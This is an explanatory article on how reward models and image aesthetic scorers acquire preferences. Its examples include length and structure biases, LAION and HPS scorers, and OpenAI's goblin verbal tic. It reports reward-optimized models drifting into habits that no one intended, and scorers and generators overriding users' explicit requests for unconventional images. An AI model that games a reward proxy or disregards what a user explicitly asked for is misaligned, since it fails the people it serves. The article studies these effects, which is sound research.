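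A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because accuracy measures how well a reward model's preferences match the annotators', not whether those preferences are stable. For example, a model that scores texts by how often they mention the sea has perfectly stable preferences, but it will get about half the pairs right if the annotators don't care about the sea.

### Structure, length and jargon

Researchers can find what a reward model responds to by changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the main remaining difference between them was the feature itself. They used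 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. People liked structure too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the structure pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

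Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in the set of comparisons that all four reward models in the study learned from. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The annotators therefore slightly favoured answers with these features, but not necessarily because of the features themselves. Experts may use more jargon and also give better answers, in which case jargon is correlated with expertise in the data, much as rhyme is with brevity in the example.

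The remedy tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues fits this explanation. They had a model rewrite rejected answers with more jargon or vaguer claims, then added the rewrites to the training data as losers against the original winners. The equivalent for poetry would be showing the reward model short poems that lose. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, and by about 17 percentage points for jargon. For structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the new pairs penalised something people like. The added data noticeably changed the models' taste but hardly changed their scores on RewardBench, the usual general test of reward models.

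Reward models can differ even in the direction of a bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues compared concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging about 170 and 480 words. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often in both versions. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models chose it less often when it was wordy, apparently because their developers had selected training data to remove a bias toward length and had overcorrected.

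These experiments, which used questions and answers rather than poems or stories, show that reward models can strongly prefer some forms to others. Finding out whether a reward model prefers free verse to sonnets would require a separate test.

### The styles of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's writing, and found a leaning that probably no judge intended.

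The measure starts with how predictable a text is to one language model, calculated as the average log-probability per byte so that long and short texts are comparable. It then subtracts the median for nine other language models. If a text scores −0.60 with one Llama model and the median of the others is −0.65, the difference is +0.05, so the text is unusually typical of that Llama model. Subtracting the median removes general familiarity, which is what typicality bias concerns. The paper then correlates these differences with a reward model's scores for 4,800 responses to real users' requests.

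For each of five reward models, the correlation between how highly a text ranked and how closely it resembled a given language model's style averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in size across ten language models. Some correlations were positive and some negative, so a reward model tended to rank texts higher if they resembled one language model and lower if they resembled another. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Squaring these figures suggests that resemblance to one language model accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in a reward model's rankings on average, and roughly 4% to 16% where the correlations were strongest.

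The effect is small for most styles and may not be entirely about style. If one language model writes better answers than the others, text typical of it will also tend to be better, and a good reward model should score it higher. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is entangled with content. They could remove much of the reward model's reliance on length by deleting a single direction in its internal representation, but they consider style too complex for this correction.

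Even a weak preference in a reward model can matter if training optimizes strongly for the reward. A language model rewarded for a certain way of phrasing things could come to favor it in every kind of writing, including poems and stories on subjects the judges never saw.

### When the request states the taste

So far the requests have left the choice of style to the model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested requests that make the desired style clear. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, along with four versions of the request, each suited to just one response. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a terse, formal answer, while a request for help with a community safety workshop for teenagers called for a longer, casual one.

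This design reveals a reward model's own taste. A reward model that ignores the request and always ranks the four responses in the same order will score exactly 50% on pairs, because it will be right when the request suits the response it ranks higher and wrong when the request suits the other. It will pick the best of the four exactly 25% of the time.

The best of 24 reward models scored 69.97% on pairs overall and 67.69% in the writing tasks. The best result for picking one response out of four was 49.27%. A model could score 70% on pairs by following the request in 40% of the comparisons and falling back on a fixed order of its own in the other 60%, though random errors could produce the same score. Either way, it's clear that even an explicit statement of taste often does not determine which response a model prefers.

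Zhou and Li also rephrased every request twice and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed exactly the same. The ranking from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model with the best pairwise score, stayed the same 57.95% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model asked to rank all four responses at once, was almost as accurate on pairs (69.77%), but its ranking stayed the same only 16.34% of the time. Judges with similar pairwise accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how stable their preferences are. Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, so results with human writing might differ.

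### Consistent taste or noise

When a reward model's training data don't determine a preference, the one it acquires can be described as either a taste or noise. On the first view, the preference is arbitrary in origin but consistent. A trained sequence classifier gives the same score to the same text and request every time, so a language model trained on its scores is rewarded for the same preference throughout training and can learn it as reliably as anything the judges wanted. On the second view, the preference is noise because the reward model, if retrained, might favour brevity where it had favoured rhyme. On this view, calling the preference the system's taste mistakes the chance result of one training run for a stable trait.

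Retraining with a new random seed is the obvious way to test which description fits. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, and turned each copy into a reward model five times. On a task that involved choosing the more helpful reply in a conversation, the largest reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet when picking the best of 16 replies, two of these models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time.

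This only partly supports the noise view. Two reward models choosing at random would disagree about 94% of the time, so a pair that disagrees on half the choices still has a lot in common. Reward models from the same pretraining run also agreed with each other more than those from different runs. Much of the seemingly random variation therefore arose in pretraining, where the seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of text the model read. Developers who retrain a reward model from the same pretrained model should expect it to regain many of the same preferences.

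Changing the pretrained model itself has more systematic effects. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. One of the questions used, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", has no correct answer. One developer had built a reward model on each, using the same preference data. The one based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

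Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement and independence higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. This pattern held across ten reward models and 54 wordings of the question. The pretrained models had the same leanings in their word probabilities before preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings for both families. Over a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Qwen. They kept the random seeds fixed, so their experiment doesn't show how much a new seed would have changed the result. But a difference that recurs across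 ten reward models from several developers can't be an accident of one training run.

None of these experiments retrained a reward model for poetry or fiction under several seeds, so we can only infer how much of a literary leaning would survive retraining. The simple model with rhyme and brevity suggests that a leaning the comparisons don't affect should persist from the starting weights and change when developers switch to a different pretrained model.

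Some preferences recur across seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues used their reward models to train a conversational model and measured how often it answered with a list. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data, so the human raters had shown no preference for them. During training with three of the five reward models, the share rose to roughly 50%. Training on the average of all five scores, which should cancel preferences specific to one seed, improved the quality of the replies, but the model still gave lists about half the time.

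## Image generators trained on aesthetic scores

A reward model for text usually measures helpfulness, and any aesthetic preference it learns is a by-product. For images, developers have built scorers to predict how much people will like the look of a picture. They use these scorers to choose training data, pick the best of several outputs, and provide the reward when training a generator.

### From ratings to a score

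Christoph Schuhmann built one of the most influential scorers, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, for LAION, a non-profit he founded to release open datasets. The predictor first uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same mathematical space, to turn a picture into a list of numbers. A small network trained on human ratings then turns that list into a score from 1 to 10.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the ratings to three sources. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography competition site, where each received about 210 votes on average. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. Schuhmann gave the three sets equal weight because the results looked best to him.

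The predictor learns from each picture's average rating, which hides disagreement just as pooling votes does. The researchers who collected the competition photographs had noticed that the ones voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional.

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is trained on comparisons between images made from the same prompt. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists 798,000 ratings from only 57 people in the dataset for the second version. HPSv2.1 uses a fine-tuned version of CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, and scores an image by how close it is to the prompt in that space. The same image can therefore score differently under different prompts.

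The developers of HPSv3, released in 2025, deliberately sought agreement in their training data. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and that training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators. Training therefore excluded pairs that divided the annotators, and HPSv3 can score such pairs only by extrapolation.

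### Filtering the training data

LAION ran its predictor over a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI pretrained the earliest versions of its Stable Diffusion generator on the filtered data. This filtering builds the predictor's preferences into the pretrained model, so a KL penalty that keeps later training close to that model would help preserve them.

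To find out what that taste is, Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The predictor also scored 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 reached 6.5. The museum result is harder to interpret because many of the images show armour, pottery and other objects, while the predictor was trained mostly on photographs entered in competitions, but that mismatch can't explain the gap between Cortès and Picasso.

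### Training a generator on the score

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to use an aesthetic score as a reward. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They treated each step as a decision and gave one reward at the end, for the finished image. Using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts for pictures of 45 common animals. During training, its outputs changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, although the prompts did not ask for drawings.

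The scores in that experiment should be treated with caution because *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a bug in the original code for the aesthetic reward. The drawings produced by training don't necessarily contradict the audit's finding of a preference for realism. The audit mostly compared works of art with one another, so the preferred realistic images could still be paintings.

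Black and colleagues also trained the generator with a reward that didn't explicitly score style. They used requests such as "a dolphin riding a bike". LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a short description of each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the request. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly have been cartoons in the pretraining data, in which case training strengthened an existing association. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case the reward indirectly favoured them.

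Later work found that generators trained on preference scores converge on a narrow range of styles. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of this to biases in the scorer. HPSv2.1, for instance, gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, a request for minimalism produced an oily, over-rendered image that HPSv2.1 scored highly and a person scored low. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the request, the same image's score fell.

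Chen and colleagues' remedy makes a similar correction automatically. They hold the generator fixed and learn a shift in the scorer's representation of the request that raises the scores of pictures the generator already makes. They then train the generator on the shifted score. They report that this preserves more variety than ordinary training and that people prefer the results. Because the shift favours what the generator produced before training, it may work partly like a KL penalty.

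A generator's output can drift in the same way even when its weights don't change. Maerten and colleagues had a language model write 20 variations of a request, rendered each with the Flux 2 generator, and used the highest-scoring variation as the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. When they scored the pictures with HPSv3, the scores rose but the pictures took on a generic, oversaturated look. In blind comparisons by six users, these pictures ranked 57 Elo points below those from the original requests. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would choose the original about 58% of the time.

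### Asking for an unattractive picture

Someone making a horror poster or a satirical collage may want an image that most people would find ugly. Guo and colleagues tested how image generators handle requests that conflict with the usual taste. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday scenes so that each asked for two to four qualities that an image-rating guide treats as bad, in areas such as lighting, colour and detail. Each of ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The same language model, whose verdicts agreed closely with people's, then judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better.

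One request was for a noisy, low-quality image with poor lighting and little background detail. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched the request 0.17 and the conventional picture 11.56, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. If the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these scores, the gap would mean odds of nearly 90,000 to one in favour of the picture that didn't match the request. The paper's other two illustrations show smaller gaps in the same direction (14.56 against 11.89, and 10.43 against 6.50).

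Across the whole set, scorers differed greatly in how often they chose the picture that fitted the request. BLIP-L and CLIP-L were not trained on preferences and measure only how well a picture matches a text.

| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
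| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The requests can't have been too complicated for models of this kind, since several preference scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP or BLIP. HPSv3's 38.1% is well below chance, which suggests a fairly consistent taste that outweighs the request. Preference training doesn't always cause this problem, as PickScore and the first HPS did about as well as the comparison model, GPT-5 (85.3%). Accuracy fell with each successive HPS version tested.

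The generators showed a similar pattern. DanceFlux is the Flux Dev generator trained further on HPSv2.1 and on a CLIP score for following the request. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten request fitted that request no better than its picture for the original caption. It also had trouble with negative emotions. When Guo and colleagues asked for faces with particular expressions and measured the match with BLIP, DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both. By contrast, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its pictures for the rewritten requests more conventionally attractive but did not significantly reduce how often they fitted the request better than the original pictures did.

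HPSv3 showed the same preference when tested on real photographs. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 competition photographs with deliberate blur, grain or other unconventional qualities, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. Even when the request asked for the unconventional style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average. Part of that gap may reflect a preference for AI-generated images over photographs, but the gap remained large when the unpolished pictures were also AI-generated. HPSv3 gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, and gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23. That average would have placed the paintings tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators.

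A taste that recurs across generated scenes, faces, photographs and paintings, and can outweigh an explicit instruction, is stable in a strong sense. It may still differ from what the raters would have wanted. People comparing pictures for ordinary requests usually want a picture that is both attractive and faithful to the request, so their choices don't show which matters more when the two conflict. For example, preferring the sharper of two holiday scenes doesn't mean that a rater would want a sharp picture when the request was for a blurred one. HPSv3 applies the raters' average taste to requests that few of them can have judged.

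Developers could argue that a product should please most people by default. Guo and colleagues accept that a default may follow majority taste, but argue that it should give way when a user explicitly asks for something else. Their results suggest that a model can do this without making ordinary pictures worse. Google's Nano Banana made attractive images from the original captions, but its images for the rewritten requests scored 9.35 points lower on HPSv3. DanceFlux's score dropped by only 1.11 points.

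### The Salon argument

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026) makes a historical objection to training on present taste. It argues that a reward model fitted to Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. That score would have matched the public's opinion at the time but not the painting's later reputation. According to the paper, every movement that overturned established taste, including Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus, was at first rejected. A generator trained to please current raters would therefore learn to avoid the kind of work that might start a new movement.

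The paper concedes that patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance, so new styles don't always meet rejection. Its rule about movements that overturned established taste is also close to true by definition, because a movement the establishment welcomes has nothing to overturn. Manet is an imperfect example too, because the official Salon's jury accepted *Olympia* for the 1865 exhibition, and the ridicule came from critics and the public.

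A larger difficulty is that current taste also rejects most bad work. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 new pictures will one day start a movement, and that current taste rejects all 10 along with 90% of the others. Of the 9,001 rejected pictures, about 0.11% will start a movement, compared with 0.10% of all the pictures. Rejection therefore barely helps identify them, and rewarding a generator for displeasing people would mostly produce bad pictures.

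In this example, a filter that keeps only the 999 pictures that current taste accepts still loses all 10 important ones, and reversing the score can't recover them. *We Built a Salon* argues that styles arise as coherent responses to particular materials, technologies and beliefs, and that a model trained on images alone learns the surface features of styles without learning what produced them. Instead of reversing the score, it proposes that a human collaborator supply a constraint, a problem that a new style could answer. It is unknown whether this would produce anything like a movement.

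The LAION predictor gives low scores to Picasso's work, which museums and the public accepted long ago. This suggests a more immediate problem than failing to recognize the art of the future. The predictor's scores mostly reflect the tastes of competition photographers and AI enthusiasts, rather than present taste in general. It also doesn't keep up as people see new things and their tastes change, because a scorer's preferences stay fixed until someone retrains it. Most of the votes date from 2002 to 2012, and Taylor and colleagues found that LAION had released no new aesthetic scorer by January 2026.

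### Scoring for one person or one request

To make the score depend on what a particular person likes or asks for, the scorer probably needs, as well as the request itself, training examples in which the less conventionally attractive picture ranks higher because the user asked for it. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 already take the request as an input, and that isn't enough. Adding a separate reward for following the request didn't prevent DanceFlux's failures either.

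Work on individual taste has produced modest gains. Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, roughly 15 per image. Their scorer, PAMELA, combines the image and prompt with information about the user, such as age and nationality, and a representation of their taste learned from past ratings. For a new user, it uses data from the people whose ratings look most similar. Given pairs of images rated by new users, PAMELA correctly predicted which one each user preferred 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3.

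The gain is more informative where people disagree. When two users prefer different pictures, a scorer that ranks pictures the same way for everyone is right 50% of the time. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users. Many of its wrong predictions involved pictures that a user had rated almost equally. Without these near-ties, PAMELA's overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

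In the blind comparisons with six users, pictures optimised for the person judging them scored 1065 Elo points, those optimised for another of the six scored 1038, and the originals scored 1016. People would therefore choose a picture tailored to them over one tailored to somebody else only about 54% of the time. A good part of PAMELA's advantage over the originals came from tastes that these users shared.

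*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a scorer that needs no extra training for each user. It takes a few pairs of pictures that the user has already chosen between, writes out the criteria that seem to matter to that person, and applies them to a new pair. Because the criteria are written, a user could check and correct them.

What a person wants from a particular request doesn't always match their general taste. An illustrator who likes clean photographs may still need a grimy, badly lit one. In one example that Maerten and colleagues present as a success, the request describes mossy rocks floating in a sea of clouds and ends with "Inspired by surrealist art." Optimising for PAMELA moved the picture away from stylised digital art and towards photographic realism. They take this as evidence that people prefer realism, even though the request named a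 different style.

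## How a personality reward gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins

A reward that applies only when a user asks for a certain style can still change how a model writes for everyone else. This happened with ChatGPT, which lets users choose its personality. Until March 2026 one of the choices was "Nerdy", which came with written instructions to enjoy the world's strangeness and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI gave this personality its own reward in training, which turned out to favour metaphors about goblins. The main account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April.

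### How OpenAI found the cause

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. Its report doesn't give the words' earlier frequency, so the rise for "goblin" could have been from 4 to 11 answers in every 100,000 or in every 100.

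GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions ask for whimsy, which explains part of this difference but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next.

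OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The figure would fit 16 out of 21, for example. If the datasets were independent, a reward unaffected by those words would have a chance of about 1 in 75 of producing a result at least that high.

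The comparison also does not show whether the word itself raised the score. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed to change only the metaphor and score the output again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon. The difference matters less for the model's habits, because training makes everything in a highly rewarded output more likely.

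The reward probably amplified a habit that already existed. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces at least occasionally. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a language blogger's search of old conversations, which found "gremlin" in an answer from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, in November 2024, a year before GPT-5.1. "Goblin" first appeared in March 2025. The blogger links both words to Tumblr, a social network where people jokingly call themselves goblins and gremlins, and suspects that a casual tone prompts the model to use them. These are one person's logs, but OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

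### Goblins where nothing rewarded them

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But it found that during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

Two rates can rise by the same relative amount and still be far apart. If goblins went from appearing in 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers, both rates would have quadrupled, but a Nerdy answer would still be 100 times as likely to contain a goblin.

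Training could have produced this pattern by raising the model's score for "goblin" by about the same amount everywhere, instead of teaching it to use the word only with Nerdy users. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by nearly the same factor, whether it started at 1% or at 0.01%, so we would expect equal relative growth.

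The Nerdy reward did not favour a model that used goblins only under the Nerdy instructions over one that used them everywhere, since both would score the same on Nerdy tasks. Similarly, the reward models that favoured rhyme and brevity fitted the same pairs of poems. On other tasks, the objective presumably neither rewarded nor penalised mentions of creatures, so an explanation of a software bug scored the same with or without a goblin. Only a KL penalty, or a judge who disliked goblins, would have pushed the rate of goblin mentions back down.

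The evidence for transfer is indirect. Something else, such as a change in the other training data, could have raised both rates. The decisive test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblin mentions still increased, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. It published charts of the rates without the underlying data, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

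### From outputs to training data

OpenAI thinks a second process, a feedback loop, carried the habit further. Developers can reuse a model's outputs as examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. If a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded outputs happen to contain a distinctive word, training makes the model use that word more often. When developers then put some of the model's writing into the fine-tuning data, the model trained on it becomes more inclined to use the word.

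Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs wouldn't by itself make it mention goblins more often. If 1% of the model's outputs mention goblins and developers fine-tune it on a random sample of all its outputs, it should go on mentioning goblins about 1% of the time. The rate grows only if some step favours the outputs that mention goblins. Suppose the reward doubles the rate in each round and fine-tuning passes the new rate on to the next model. After three rounds, the rate is 8%. If developers then remove the reward, the rate stops growing but stays near 8% for as long as they keep training on the old outputs. This would explain why OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data as well as removing the reward.

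Fine-tuning can also spread a habit beyond its original setting. If developers reuse a joke written for a user of the Nerdy personality as training data but leave out the Nerdy instructions, the model learns the joke as an example of how to answer anyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the instructions with the outputs it reused.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Because the words themselves were in the data, the model could have learned the habit directly from them rather than through unrelated material. But OpenAI doesn't report what share of the data these examples made up, or compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained without them. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally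 transforms into internet culture*, objects that OpenAI doesn't say how much of the effect came from the Nerdy instructions, the reward, the fine-tuning data, or users who repeated the model's slang back to it.

### How stable the habit was

The habit kept the same direction across contexts, but its strength varied, as the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and other responses shows. The blogger Ace Linguist never saw Codex mention a goblin, and suspects that always addressing it in an authoritative voice is the reason. This variation isn't necessarily instability, since mentioning a goblin arguably suits a joke better than a code review.

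GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the best evidence that the habit persisted from one model to the next. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. This is weaker evidence of a stable preference than if the habit had survived further training on unrelated material, because GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins and may have taught it the habit afresh.

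Arena, a website that evaluates AI models, also found an increase in goblin mentions in its own traffic. In a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena notes that the models it tested had no instruction against mentioning gremlins. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), the increase was especially noticeable when GPT-5.5 was not in its high-thinking mode. Arena's counts are the main outside check on OpenAI's, though both measure the same thing, word frequency.

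For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction for GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's question clearly called for it. The same instructions included having a "vivid inner life", so OpenAI was still asking for some kind of personality. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban for users who want the creatures back. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit should return when the ban is removed, but OpenAI gives no counts of creature mentions with and without the ban.

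It is unclear whether the changes to training worked for later models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. In the reports they collected on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, users complain of dense wording and repeated explanations. Bogdanovici expects a model that no longer mentions goblins to develop another stylistic marker, which a count of creature words would not detect.

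### A taste or a verbal tic

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Frequency alone can't identify one, since goblins may need to come up often in a conversation about folklore. They propose also counting how often people judge the expression unnecessary where it appears. Some of the examples that users posted would probably count. Business Insider describes GPT-5.5 offering "an even shorter goblin version" of an answer and referring to "goblin bandwidth", and "goblin" adds almost nothing to either phrase. If the habit is a verbal tic, the evaluation behind it came from the reward during training, and the model kept only a higher probability of producing certain words.

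The range of creatures the models mentioned might point to a taste for small, disreputable animals, since a habit involving one word wouldn't spread to raccoons and pigeons. But OpenAI describes the reward as favouring creature metaphors in general, so it could have boosted each word separately, and the published audit figure covers only "goblin" and "gremlin". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces an example in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something more like a goblin. A consistent tendency to draw goblin-like creatures would be hard to explain as a habit about words, but one clumsy drawing can't establish it.

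A commenter in the discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* suggested that such metaphors are a compact way to explain how messy systems behave. If calling a bug a gremlin does help readers understand it, then usefulness explains part of the habit and taste explains less of it. OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

The closest thing to a test of what the models would choose is *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, in which a forum user reported asking five OpenAI models short questions, ten times each. One question asked for a creature beginning with G, another for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and a third asked whether goblins are good or bad. The table shows the results without any added instructions.

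| Model | Named "goblin" as the creature | Named "goblin" as the favourite word | Called goblins good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5, the model that made the news for mentioning goblins, never chose a goblin. Its opinion of them was also unstable. It called goblins bad all ten times it was asked, but good all ten times when the forum user added the Codex instructions, which include the ban.

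The forum user took these results as evidence that reward training wasn't the cause. OpenAI's later report points to reward training, but the results are compatible with that, because a reward for metaphors in playful prose needn't change which animal a model names when asked for one. The results are stronger evidence against a general fondness for goblins, but still weak. A model that picked "goblin" 20% of the time would still name something else in all ten attempts about 11% of the time. The forum user also set the models to reason at length, and Arena had found the habit less noticeable in that mode.

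A better test would be to offer GPT-5.5 a choice between metaphors. An experimenter could write pairs of explanations that differ only in their imagery, such as a goblin hiding in the software or a leak in a pipe, and check that people find both equally clear. The experimenter would then ask GPT-5.5 to choose between them, in both orders and in many wordings. Choosing the goblin about half the time would suggest a tic. Choosing it much more often would be ambiguous, because a model may favour a text just because it contains words the model often produces. Some pairs should therefore use creatures that GPT-5.5 rarely mentions, perhaps kobolds or badgers. If it favoured those too, that would suggest a taste for creature metaphors rather than a habit confined to particular words. Running the same pairs on GPT-4o would help show whether the leaning predated the Nerdy reward.

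## Choosing between names, numbers and invented cities

To help separate a model's taste from a habit of producing certain words, researchers can offer it two equally good options, in both orders and in many wordings. Blumer and colleagues did this with personal names, numbers and fictional cities.

### The design

The researchers drew 200 different numbers at random from 0 to 999, took the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names from the 2020 US Census, and used a list of invented cities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each domain, they arranged the items in random order around a circle and paired neighbours, giving 200 pairs, with each item in two. They asked about each pair in both orders and in 50 wordings, making 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 comparisons for each domain and model. The model had to reply with only the chosen item.

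The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B, though the city results exclude Qwen. To describe the choices, they defined 29 features, such as the size of a number or the share of vowels in a name. For each feature, they counted how often the item with more of that feature won, ignoring ties. A win rate of 50% means no leaning either way.

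With so few pairs, a model whose tastes had nothing to do with these features could still seem to favour some of them by chance. To see how large this effect can be, Blumer and colleagues ranked the items at random and settled every comparison by that ranking, repeating the procedure 25,000 times for each domain. In one random ranking, larger numbers won only 41% of the time. For a feature that differs between the two items in nearly all 200 pairs, about 95% of random rankings should give a win rate between 42% and 58%. The range for primes is wider, roughly 35% to 65%, because only 28% of the number pairs compare a prime with a non-prime.

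### What the models favoured

The table gives win rates for the main features, followed by how often each model picked the option it saw first.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Prime number | 64% | 60% | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Name more popular for babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
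| Name more popular for babies in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
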